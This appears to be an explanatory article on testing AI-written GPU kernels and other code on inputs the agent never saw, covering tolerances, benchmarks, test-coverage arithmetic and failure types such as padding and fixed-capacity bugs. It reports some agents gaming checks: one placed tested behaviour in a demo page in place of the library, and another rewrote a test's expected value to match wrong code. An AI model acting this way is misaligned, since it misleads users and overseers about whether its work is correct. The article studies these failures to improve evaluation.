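# Testing AI-written code on inputs the agent never saw

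## Kernels, input configurations and correctness tests

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Before handing over a program, it usually runs the program on a few inputs and stops when the outputs are right. In unseen-input testing, a tester runs the finished program on other valid inputs that the agent could not inspect or run, and measures how correct and fast the program still is. Most of the evidence concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic inside neural networks. Kernels suit this method because a tester can list their possible inputs as array sizes and number formats, and can detect errors by checking the numbers they output.

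### Kernels and blocks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, each executing the same code on different data. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU when ordinary code on the host computer launches it. A kernel typically computes one operation, such as a matrix product. The programmer groups the threads into blocks of a fixed size, at most 1,024 threads on current NVIDIA hardware, and each block handles one piece of the data.

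NVIDIA's first worked example adds two vectors of 1,024 numbers with four blocks of 256 threads. Each thread computes its position from its block's number and its own number within the block, then adds one pair. Four times 256 is 1,024, so every thread has a pair to add. Vectors of 1,000 numbers still need four blocks, but the last block has only 232 pairs for its 256 threads. To keep the other 24 threads from reading and writing past the end of the arrays, the kernel checks that each thread's position is within the vector before accessing memory. A test at length 1,024 passes with or without this check.

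Softmax will serve as the example from here on. It turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that add up to one. For an entry x_j in a row whose largest entry is m, the output is

exp(x_j − m) / Σ_k exp(x_k − m).

Subtracting m leaves the result unchanged and keeps the exponentials from overflowing. Triton's *Fused Softmax* is a tutorial for Triton, a language for writing kernels in Python, and its kernel loads each row as a single block. Triton allows only blocks with a power-of-two number of elements. A row of 37 columns therefore needs a block of 64, in which 27 positions hold no data. The kernel fills them with minus infinity: they can never be the maximum, and since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, they add nothing to the sum. A row of 64 columns fills its block exactly and needs no padding at all. (In NVIDIA's usage a block is a group of threads, in Triton's a group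 of array elements. For testing, the fixed size is what counts.)

### Shapes, dtypes and the input contract

The shape of an array is the list of its dimensions, such as 64 rows by 37 columns. Its dtype is the number format of its elements. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, and FP8 uses eight. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 but divide them differently between range and precision. An input configuration is one choice of shapes, dtypes and any other parameters the operation takes. For softmax, the other parameter is the axis along which the numbers must add up to one. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 210 operations, tests softmax on three shapes (1 by 256, 4,096 by 256, and 200 by 2,560 by 3), three dtypes and two axes. That makes 18 configurations, and a kernel counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

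A configuration does not specify an input's values, so two 64-by-37 FP32 matrices with different random entries are different inputs with the same configuration.

Speed varies with the configuration too. The Triton tutorial compares its softmax kernel with the one built into PyTorch, a neural-network library, on FP32 matrices of 4,096 rows. At 256 columns, the Triton kernel moves 477 gigabytes per second and PyTorch's moves 688. At 2,176 columns, the Triton kernel is faster, at 1,239 gigabytes per second against 963. A kernel that is faster than another at one matrix shape may therefore be slower at a different shape.

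A kernel has to be correct on every configuration in its input contract, which is the set of inputs the program must handle. The tutorial's kernel is for matrices whose rows fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, so longer rows are outside its contract and failing on them is not a bug. PyTorch's softmax, by contrast, accepts tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions) of any shape.

A contract can be as narrow as a single shape. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an early and widely used benchmark, includes with every task a function that generates the exact input tensors the kernel needs to handle, so a kernel that works for only one shape is acceptable. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a later audit, describes six kernels that language-model judges had flagged as suspect. Manual review cleared two of them as legitimate specialisations to the tested shape, because the judges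 had demanded equivalence "for arbitrary inputs", which is more than the benchmark requires. Whether the softmax kernel that fails at 64 by 37 is defective therefore depends on its contract, and the question can't be settled unless that contract is written down.

### Comparing outputs within a tolerance

No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, so testers check a sample of inputs. They generate random arrays of a given shape and dtype, run both the kernel and a reference on them, and compare the outputs element by element. The reference is a trusted implementation whose output is treated as correct. For softmax, it is usually PyTorch's function.

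Demanding identical outputs would reject good kernels. A computer stores each number in a finite number of bits and rounds whatever does not fit, and drisspg (2025), in a post on PyTorch's default tolerances, explains that they exist to allow for this rounding error alone. Two correct kernels that add the same row in a different order round at different moments and end up with slightly different sums. The usual test, which PyTorch's *torch.testing* documents, therefore accepts an output x against a reference value y when

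|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for values near zero, while the error allowed by the relative tolerance, rtol, grows with the size of the right answer. PyTorch's default atol is 0.00001 in FP32, FP16 and BF16, but its default rtol rises from 0.0000013 in FP32 to 0.001 in FP16 and 0.016 in BF16, the least precise of the three. The average entry in a 37-column softmax row is 1/37, or about 0.027. For an entry of that size, the defaults allow an error of about 0.00001 in FP32 and 0.00044 in BF16, roughly 44 times as much.

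Setting the tolerance takes judgement, and benchmarks differ. When an operation sums many terms, Zang and colleagues multiply atol by the number of terms, since longer sums accumulate more rounding error. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, argues that benchmark tolerances are typically one to three orders of magnitude above a kernel's actual error, so real mistakes can pass. Whether they pass can also depend on the input's shape. Each row of a softmax output adds up to one, so in a row of 131,072 columns the average entry is about 0.0000076, which is less than PyTorch's default atol. A kernel could output zero in place of such an entry and the comparison would accept it.

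### The agent's loop and the central evaluation

An agent that optimises a kernel gets a directory with the source code and commands for compiling, checking and timing it. Its work looks much like a human engineer's. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker AMD, includes an abridged log of one session in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, speeds up a Triton kernel for a specialised matrix product.

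The agent reads the source, compiles it and runs the correctness command. The original kernel passes all five test cases and takes 0.342 milliseconds on the first. The agent then changes two block sizes and the way the kernel accumulates its sums, and recompiles. The third test case now exceeds the tolerance, so the agent reverts one of the block sizes and adjusts the masking. All five cases pass again, and the first takes 0.298 milliseconds. Next, the agent tries loading data into on-chip memory ahead of time. This version does not compile because it needs more on-chip memory than the chip has. The agent changes the kernel to load a smaller piece of the matrix, recompiles, passes the tests and gains another five per cent.

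All of this is self-testing, in which the agent decides which checks to run and when it has run enough. Central evaluation starts after the session ends, when the agent can no longer change anything. The benchmark's own scripts recompile the final kernel, compare it with the reference and time it. In the logged session, the central evaluation measured an average speedup of 1.23 times across five shapes.

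Zang and colleagues tell agents to write the kernel, run the verification command, fix what fails and "repeat until all tests pass". The agents may then tune the kernel for speed and verify it again. Work on correctness therefore ends when the supplied tests pass, and the workflow has no step for trying other inputs.

### From one shape per task to withheld shapes

The original KernelBench check is the simplest of the main evaluations in this field, and later ones are mostly responses to it. The benchmark has 250 tasks, from single operations to whole network architectures. In each, a language model receives PyTorch code and writes a replacement with custom kernels. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the input shape and dtype for each task, drew five sets of random values, and compared the replacement's output with the original code's on all five.

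The choice of five random inputs was based on a trial with 100 generated kernels. Of these, 27 failed to compile or crashed, and four returned arrays of the wrong shape. Of the other 69, 50 were right on all five inputs and on all 100 inputs of a longer test, and 19 were wrong on every input in both tests. Since no kernel was right on some random values and wrong on others, the trial supports using five inputs and suggests that testing more random values at the same shape finds very little. It provides no evidence about other shapes, because every input had the shape the task prescribed.

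One of the benchmark's own examples multiplies a 256-by-131,072 matrix by a 131,072-by-256 matrix. The sample solution divides the result into 16-by-16 blocks and includes a bounds check for partly filled blocks. Because 256 is a multiple of 16, no block is ever partly filled, and the kernel would still pass all five comparisons without the check.

In a revision, *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the input arrays because dozens of tasks had been finishing in microseconds, so quickly that launching the kernel could take far longer than the computation. The simpler tasks now took between one and 15 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100. The lab also added an optional generator that draws input values from several probability distributions instead of only the normal distribution. Both changes improve the measurement at the chosen shape, but each kernel is still tested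 at only that shape.

Later benchmarks added several shapes per operation. KernelGenBench has 18 configurations for softmax, and *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) includes a set of 200 operations for testing changing shapes. For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues sampled 440 shapes for 30 operations from production traces at Alibaba. In AgentKernelArena (May 2026), Younesian and colleagues at AMD show the agent several configurations and withhold others for a final test. They believe theirs is the first systematic evaluation of this kind. However, Lange, Sun and colleagues had already timed kernels on shapes not used to optimise them in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), although those kernels came from an evolutionary search rather than the commercial coding agents that AMD's team tested.

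### Two different gaps

Suppose an agent writes a softmax kernel for a task with two visible shapes, 64 by 256 and 4,096 by 1,024, each in FP32 and BF16. To save time, it tests only the FP32 cases, which pass. The central evaluation then runs all four configurations, and the kernel fails in BF16. The agent's tests missed a failure on configurations it could have run. Younesian and colleagues observed this gap between self-testing and central evaluation in tasks where agents optimise existing kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA language. In each run, one or two of the 24 kernels passed the agent's internal checks but failed the central ones. They attributed these failures to errors that occasionally exceeded the tolerance.

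Suppose the kernel passes all four configurations, both when the agent runs them and in the central evaluation. Both widths are powers of two, so no row has needed padding. If the kernel mishandles padding, it will fail at 64 by 37, and the visible tests could not have revealed the bug. This is a gap between results on seen and unseen configurations. In AgentKernelArena, some kernels that passed on every visible shape failed on unseen ones, including one that stopped with an error because it had room for only 32 rows.

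An agent that runs every visible check on its final version, using the evaluator's tolerances, will rarely get a different result in central evaluation. But those checks can't catch a kernel that fails on an input shape they don't include, such as 64 by 37. A benchmark that scores only visible configurations records that kernel as correct, along with whatever speedup it achieved. Finding the fault requires testing a configuration that the agent never saw but that the input contract covers.

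## Why an agent's own tests cover few configurations

An agent with a command line can test its softmax kernel on a 64 by 37 input at any point in the session, using a few lines of Python to compare the result with PyTorch's function. Agents seem to write such tests rarely, although there is little direct evidence for kernels. Younesian and colleagues observe from session logs that agents "typically test only a subset of input configurations", but they don't report a measured rate.

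In the published session, the agent ran the correctness command four times, but all 20 checks came from the same five cases, and the log contains no others. The few HIP kernels that failed only in the central evaluation are weaker evidence of narrow testing, because AMD's team attributed those failures to tolerances rather than untested shapes.

### The supplied tests become the definition of done

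The prompt for the logged task sets both tolerances at 0.05 for FP16, calls for up to three versions of the kernel, and states that the framework will check correctness automatically. It includes no instruction to test other shapes. An agent that follows the prompt exactly has finished once the five cases pass and the kernel is faster.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents that were given a test suite with agents that were not. In each of 18 runs, an agent had to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library in a different framework. All the runs used GitHub's Copilot CLI, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues scored each result with 222 tests of its behaviour. In six runs the agent had no access to these tests. In the other 12 it could run them and see by name which ones passed, but could not read their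 source.

Without the suite, the Claude agent wrote 10 or 11 test files per run, and its libraries passed between 165 and 189 of the 222 tests. With the suite, its libraries passed all 222 tests in every run, and it delivered no test files of its own. In five of its six runs with the suite, the GPT agent put behaviour that the suite checked into the demo page that the tests ran against, and left the matching parts of the library unused or never wrote them. In two of those five runs, the prompt described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal".

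The study covered only one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Their results also suggest that removing the supplied tests does not lead agents to test widely on their own. The six runs without the suite each missed between 33 and 74 behaviours, because the agents' own unit tests never reached the interactive parts of the table. In one run, the agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

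### Time limits explain only part of it

Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix involves three sizes. With ten values for each size, three dtypes and two memory layouts (rows first or columns first), there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 configurations, and five tests cover 0.08% of them. At one second per configuration, testing them all would take 100 minutes. Younesian and colleagues gave each agent 60 minutes for the whole task, including reading the code and trying several versions.

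Checking takes even longer when the reference code is slow. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models convert 30 numerical routines from C to GPU kernels. For one routine at a large size, they estimate that the C code would need about 62 minutes on a single CPU thread, while the agent's kernel took 13 seconds. An agent comparing the two outputs at that size has to wait for the C code to finish.

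The same study is also good evidence that time is not the main constraint. Zhang and colleagues set no budget limit. They gave each agent one example input and a local check, and let it decide what else to test and when to stop. OpenAI's models averaged 6 to 23 minutes per kernel, and the four large Claude models averaged 2.1 to 5.7 hours. Much of the Claude models' extra work went into making the kernels faster. Between 36% and 43% of their shell commands searched over parameters, for instance by running the kernel with each candidate block size.

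Agents also looped over input sizes. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify these loops by purpose, such as confirming that every size passes or finding the size at which the code should switch from a simple routine for small inputs to a tiled one. A loop of the second kind runs the kernel at many sizes, but it compares running times and may never check an output.

Bugs remained even with unlimited time. Of 840 sessions, 766 produced code that passed the hidden checks. A language model then read that code for bugs on other allowed inputs, a separate agent ran the suspected cases, and human reviewers confirmed failures in 28 of the 766. Some of these kernels failed at particular sizes, including four that launched no threads on very small inputs and a matrix factorisation that was wrong at sizes 6,469, 8,191 and 16,381. Testing more sizes would not have caught others, including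 four that failed on a second call with the same data and one that hung on roughly its 2.5-millionth call. The true number is probably higher than 28, because the testing agent ran only the cases the language model had flagged.

### One misreading in both code and tests

An agent that assumes every row has a power-of-two width will write a softmax kernel without padding, then test it at 256 and 1,024 columns. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on independent checks for agent-written software, follows the software researchers Knight and Leveson in calling this a correlated failure. Code and tests based on the same interpretation of a task go wrong on the same inputs.

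An agent's misreading can affect a test through the expected answer or the choice of input. In kernel tests, the expected answer is usually right because PyTorch computes it. But the agent still chooses the inputs, so it has to think of trying 37 columns.

In ordinary code the model often has to work out the expected answer itself, and bugs in the existing code can affect the tests it writes. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found a fault-detection rate of 14% when models wrote their tests after faulty code, significantly lower than when they wrote tests independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw the buggy code wrote, on average, 138 tests that accepted the bug and 104 that caught it, or 3.8% and 3.0% of all their tests.

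Writing the tests from the specification alone removes the influence of the code, but the model can still misread the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on suites that four models wrote this way. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct human implementation. On requests that the model itself had got wrong, its suites rejected 13% to 84% of the wrong implementations. The 13% figure is for Claude Fable 5 and is very uncertain (interval 1% to 29%) because only seven repositories qualified.

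A second agent could write the tests instead. *Who Verifies the Builder?* warns that the second agent will repeat the first agent's misreading if it sees the first agent's code, reasoning or tests, and that two agents running the same model still share their training data. The paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or the models must also differ.

### Wrong finite-element code that passed its own checks

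The most detailed account of failed self-testing comes from finite element analysis rather than GPU programming. Finite element analysis computes how a structure deforms by dividing it into many small elements. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 tasks in this field. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 1,020 runs. The agents could run code, write tests and revise their work, with up to two hours and two million tokens per run. The benchmark then compared each submitted function with a reference implementation on inputs that were not in the prompt.

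Agents submitted code in 926 runs, and 249 of the submissions were wrong. In all 249, the agent had run its own checks, and none of these runs had hit a limit. One harness accepted a submission whenever the agent's latest code had run without an error, however little that code tested.

Three language models labelled the weaknesses in each agent's checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where their labels differed. A submission could receive several labels.

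| Weakness in the agent's checks | Submissions | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant geometries, loads, outputs or state variables | 182 | 73.1% |
| Agent relied on general properties as evidence of correct numbers | 175 | 70.3% |
| Code and expected answer shared an error or unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| Agent altered the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
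| Agent changed the code after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| Assertions were too loose to detect meaningful errors | 11 | 4.4% |

The most common weakness is testing only on simple inputs, much like testing a kernel only on powers of two. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. The tests passed, but the solver failed on a distorted mesh. On the same task, GLM-5.2 concluded that its solver was right because the stiffness matrix was symmetric and the solver behaved correctly under rigid motion. A wrong solver can have both properties, and this one also failed on the distorted mesh.

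Two runs by Kimi K3 went wrong in ways that more test inputs alone might not have fixed. In a task on how a metal hardens as it deforms, the model misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its code and its tests' expected results, so its tests passed but four of the five benchmark checks failed. In a related task, its test started with the correct expected stress and exposed an error in the code. Instead of fixing the code, the model replaced the expected value with a calculation that gave the same wrong answer, and three of five checks failed.

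The 73.1% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents test narrowly in general. Hamdi and colleagues did not label the successful runs, whose tests may have been just as narrow. The judges could also see the benchmark's results, and it is easy to notice that the tests lack a distorted mesh after learning that one broke the solver.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two agents. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source. Of 85 submissions, 79 (93%) were correct. When each model worked alone, in a single response and without running any code, Astra got 82% correct and Fable 87%. Neither model was tested alone with the same tools, so part of the gain may come from being able to run code. But a separate tester did help in one run with the roles reversed. Fable's code matched a known solution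 for a uniform deformation to about eleven decimal places, but Astra's tests with other loads and meshes revealed two separate errors.

### More tests are not necessarily wider tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that telling agents to test more would remedy narrow testing. The study analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The standard prompt recommended testing edge cases and left the details to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8% of them, while MiniMax M2 wrote test files for 98.6% and solved 61.0%. Chen and colleagues also gave four models prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences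 was statistically significant.

Agents may well lose little by skipping their own tests when they fix a reported issue, but the study by Chen and colleagues doesn't show that this holds more generally. It counted test files, and a file can run one input or a thousand. The files also contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one, so the agents were often using them to see what the program did. And the benchmark scores each fix with its own fixed tests, which can miss failures on other inputs just as the agent's tests can.

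Agents seem to include tests about as often as people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found tests in 42.9% of code contributions that involved an agent and 40.0% of those that people wrote alone. The tests may differ more in what they exercise. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that agents are more likely to add mocks, which stand in for real components and return prepared answers. Tests with mocks are easy to generate but may be worse at checking how real components interact. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that scores tests partly by whether they fail on deliberately broken code, finds that better models write fewer tests and target them more precisely.

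### What five passing tests can detect

Suppose a share p of all valid configurations fails, and a tester draws n of them at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If a kernel fails on 10% of configurations, five random tests will all pass with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. A tester needs 29 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05. If only 1% of configurations fail, the tester needs 299. Five random passes rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 45%.

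This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of configurations. Twenty-nine random tests are about as good for a matrix product with 6,000 configurations as for one with six million, so a large input space does not by itself make adequate testing impractical. But running the same five cases after every change, as the agent in AMD's session did, still tests the final kernel on only five configurations.

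The formula also overstates how much self-testing catches, because agents don't choose their tests at random. For example, a softmax kernel that mishandles padding might fail at every width that is not a power of two. Only 11 of the widths from 1 to 1,024 columns are powers of two, so the kernel would fail at the other 1,013 (99%). Five random widths would all miss the bug about once in seven billion tries. An agent that tests 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 columns would always miss it, even if it added 2,048 and 4,096.

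The chance that an agent's own tests miss a bug depends on q, the fraction of the configurations it would choose that fail. All n tests pass with probability (1 − q)^n. In this example q is zero even though p is 0.99, so no number of further tests from the same family will find the bug, but a single test at 37 columns will. Deliberately picking awkward sizes can raise q above p.

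## How generated code comes to depend on the tested inputs

A single test at 37 columns finds the padding bug because 37 lacks a property that all the tested widths shared. Other kernels break for the same reason. Their tested inputs all shared a property, such as having at most 32 rows or using the same number format, and some line of the code is correct only for inputs with that property.

Younesian and colleagues describe six failing kernels from AgentKernelArena. The first four in the table failed on unseen configurations, while the last two failed in the ordinary central evaluation, on configurations the agents could have run themselves.

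| Kernel | Agent and model | Input it failed on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Cursor Agent, Opus 4.7 | 64 rows | Stopped with an error |
| KDLoss | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 37 channels | Stopped with an error |
| count_expert_tokens | Cursor Agent, Composer 2 | A number of experts that is not a power of two | Did not compile |
| fla_fused_recurrent | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | One unseen shape | Output wrong by up to 4.70 |
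| moe_gemm | Not named | FP8 numbers | Output outside the tolerance |
| A Triton kernel, not named | Not named | Boolean values with zero padding | Did not compile |

Cursor Agent is the coding agent of the code editor Cursor, and Composer 2 is Cursor's own model.

### Fixed capacity

In the Feedforward task, the agent had to write a HIP kernel from a PyTorch description of a common neural-network component. Its kernel was 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch on the visible shapes. But the agent had used a constant called MAX_ROWS to reserve on-chip memory for only 32 rows, so an unseen input with 64 rows stopped the program. The agent's kernel for KDLoss, a loss function for training one model to imitate another, failed in the same way. It was 28.9 times as fast as the baseline on the visible shapes, but it had room for only 32 channels and stopped when it received 37.

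Fixing a size like this can make code simpler and faster. The simplest way to reserve on-chip memory in HIP or CUDA is to declare an array whose length is fixed at compile time. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 with a loop that always runs 64 times. Because that number is fixed, the compiler can write out the 64 steps one after another and keep the values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The constant that makes a kernel fast may therefore also break it at another size, though fixing a size can be legitimate if the input contract allows it.

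Raising the constant doesn't always help. On the MI300X, the AMD chip in these tests, each compute unit has 64 kilobytes of shared on-chip memory. Thirty-two rows of 512 FP32 numbers fill it exactly (32 × 512 × 4 bytes = 65,536 bytes), so a kernel that keeps all its rows there could not hold 64. It would have to be rewritten to process the rows in batches, which might make it slower.

Both error messages give the constant's name and value, so both programs evidently compare the input with the limit before continuing. Without that check, the Feedforward kernel could have written its 33rd row past the end of the array, overwriting other data.

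### Sizes that must be powers of two

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The count_expert_tokens kernel counts how many tokens each expert receives. Composer 2 used Triton's built-in histogram function for this, with the number of experts as the number of bins. The function only works when the number of bins is a power of two, and the number of experts happened to be one in every visible configuration. According to Triton's reference documentation, *arange*, which generates a run of consecutive integers, also requires the end of its range to be a power of two.

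The failure appeared late because Triton compiles a kernel while the program is running and recompiles it when certain parameters change. The kernel compiled for the visible configurations, and the compiler rejected it only when an unseen configuration had a different number of experts. Rounding up the number of bins fixes this. For 60 experts, the kernel counts into 64 bins and ignores the last four.

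Visible tests may not reveal such a rule to an agent. For an example task that normalises the rows of a matrix, Younesian and colleagues list the five visible shapes, whose dimensions are all powers of two: 32 by 128, 64 by 512, 128 by 1,024, 256 by 2,048 and 512 by 4,096.

Faster memory access can make code depend on a weaker condition, that a size is a multiple of four. GPUs can load four FP32 numbers in one instruction, but the 16 bytes must begin at an address that is a multiple of 16. A row of 64 columns takes 256 bytes, so if the first row starts at a suitable address, all the others do too. A row of 37 columns takes 148 bytes, which is not a multiple of 16, so a four-number load at the start of the second row crashes. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write optimised kernels for 60 KernelBench problems. One kernel loaded several numbers at once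 without checking the alignment and crashed on the benchmark's own inputs, so the ordinary test was enough to catch it.

People who write kernels by hand also leave gaps like these. Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, analysed 300 closed bug reports from seven widely used libraries. In one report, a call to the attention library FlashInfer failed because no version of the kernel supported a group size of three.

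### The partly filled last block

In the softmax tutorial from Triton, a single line fills the empty positions of a padded row with minus infinity:

`row = tl.load(input_ptrs, mask=mask, other=-float('inf'))`

The mask marks the columns that exist, and `other` is the value used for the rest. If a model writes `other=0.0` instead of the correct value, the kernel still compiles, runs and returns an array of the right shape.

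Take the row (1, 2, 3) in a block of four. Its largest entry is 3, so the correct denominator is

e^(1−3) + e^(2−3) + e^(3−3) = 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.503,

and the largest probability is 1/1.503 = 0.665. With a zero in the fourth position, the kernel adds e^(0−3) = 0.050. The denominator becomes 1.553 and the largest probability 0.644. All three outputs are about 3% too small, and they add up to 0.968 instead of one. A row with four real values has no empty position, so the same code gives the exact answer.

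The size of the error also depends on the values. Adding one to every entry doesn't change a softmax, so the right answer for (2, 3, 4) is still 0.665. The faulty kernel returns 0.657, because the extra term is only e^(−4). Du and colleagues give KernelBench's absolute and relative tolerances as 0.01 each, which allows an error of about 0.017 here. The check would reject the faulty kernel on (1, 2, 3), where it is off by 0.021, and accept it on (2, 3, 4), where it is off by 0.008. On (−3, −2, −1) the padding is larger than any real entry, and the kernel returns 0.237 instead of 0.665.

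The tutorial tests its kernel on a matrix of 1,823 rows and 781 columns, chosen to show whether the padding works. Each row of 781 values leaves 243 positions empty in a 1,024-element block. The test values come from a normal distribution, so filling those positions with zeros would make the outputs about 16% too small on average, far more than rounding could explain.

Generated code can also omit the last block. If a program adds vectors of 1,000 numbers in blocks of 256 and rounds the number of blocks down, it launches only three blocks and never computes the last 232 sums. The mistake has no effect on vectors of 1,024 numbers, which fill exactly four blocks.

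Language models make mistakes in this part of the code. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that when the same model wrote kernels in both CUDA and Triton, 80% of the CUDA failures were compile errors in the code around the kernel, while the Triton failures occurred inside the kernel, on indexing and masking.

### Planted bugs and the fixed-shape check

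Sarkar assembled 24 small kernels for *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* to find out how much a test at one shape misses. Fifteen were correct. Sarkar planted bugs in the other nine, basing them on mistakes that language models are known to make, such as a missing square root or a padding value of zero. Some kernels were stand-ins written with NumPy, a Python library, rather than real GPU kernels.

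All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed shape. Sarkar then drew 30 random cases for each kernel and number format, with deliberately awkward sizes among the candidates, and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference. This test rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

The Triton softmax with zero padding failed 13 of its 30 cases. It failed none of 10 when Sarkar used only regular widths and six of 10 when he used only boundary widths. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, repeated the comparison with eight cases for each set of widths. The bug never appeared with widths of 128, 256 and 512, but it appeared in five of the eight cases with widths of 1, 3 and 7.

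The code probably passes at boundary widths because the padding bug has little or no effect there. A row with a single column can fill its block without padding, since one is a power of two. In very wide rows, the error can be too small for a test to detect. At 1,025 columns, with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, more than a thousand padding zeros would change the largest output by only about 0.00002.

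Sarkar divides the nine bugs into six that are visible at practically every shape and three that are visible only at some. The first group includes the missing square roots and a GELU (a common activation function) without its factor of 0.5. The second consists of two softmax padding bugs and a matrix product that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. The overwriting causes no error when the whole sum fits in one step.

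All nine bugs passed the fixed-shape checks, which makes such checks look worse than they usually are. Sarkar explains that the six general bugs passed partly because the tolerance was wider than the error. The tolerance would have to be very wide to miss a GELU without its factor of 0.5, which returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 would catch that error at any shape. The three shape-dependent bugs are better evidence for testing at other shapes, because a tighter tolerance would not expose them at a shape where the output is correct.

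Sarkar's results show which mistakes a check can miss. As he states, they don't measure how often any model fails, because he planted the bugs.

Du and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They used fixed rules to introduce 10,303 faults into correct CUDA kernels for KernelBench problems, and found valid inputs that expose 7,384 of them. KernelBench's own check missed 16.9% of those 7,384. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 22.9% of boundary faults, such as a deleted bounds check or a block count rounded down. They attribute the boundary misses to test inputs whose shapes fill their blocks exactly, so the code for leftover elements never runs. These faults are also artificial, so the percentages describe the check rather than any model's code.

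### Errors that grow with length

The fla_fused_recurrent kernel carries a state from each step of a sequence to the next, so an error at an early step can affect all the later ones. Opus 4.6 wrote a version that passed on the visible shapes, but on one unseen shape its output differed from the reference by up to 4.70.

Younesian and colleagues infer that the way the agent divided the work into tiles accumulates numerical error at other sequence lengths. That is plausible, but they don't publish the code or the size of the correct outputs. An error as large as 4.70 could also come from a simple bug in how the code passes state from one tile to the next.

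Summing a list of ones in FP16 is a simple example of an error that depends on input length. FP16 keeps 11 significant bits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that adds the entries one at a time therefore returns the correct sum for 1,024 or 2,048 entries, but for 4,096 entries it returns 2,048, half the correct answer. Programmers usually avoid this by keeping the running total in FP32, even when the inputs and outputs are FP16.

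An agent optimizing for speed may stop keeping the running total in FP32, and a test at a short length may not catch the resulting error. KernelBench's check missed 78.6% of the precision-reducing faults that Du and colleagues introduced, such as keeping a running total in FP16. The errors were too small on the check's inputs to exceed its tolerance.

### Number formats

The moe_gemm kernel performs the matrix products in a mixture-of-experts model. After an agent optimised it, the kernel passed all the standard FP16 tests but failed in FP8. Younesian and colleagues attribute the failure to rounding differences that the optimisation introduced and that the tighter FP8 tolerances exposed.

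FP8 leaves little room for such differences. In one common version, the next number after 1 is 1.125, compared with about 1.001 in FP16. If an optimisation changes when the kernel rounds its intermediate results, a value near the midpoint between two representable numbers can round to the other one. That changes the value by about 0.1% in FP16 and by as much as 12.5% in FP8.

The unnamed Triton kernel failed because of a type mismatch, not rounding. Triton fixes the type of every variable when it compiles, and the agent had written an if-else in which both branches assign to the same variable. For boolean inputs with zero padding, one branch produced 64 one-bit values and the other produced 64 eight-bit values, so the kernel did not compile. For the standard inputs, the two types matched and the kernel compiled.

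### Loud and silent failures

Four of the six AgentKernelArena kernels failed loudly, meaning that the program stopped with an error. Two of these had fixed capacity, and two did not compile. The other two, the recurrent kernel and moe_gemm, failed silently, meaning that the program finished but returned wrong numbers. A softmax with zero padding also fails silently.

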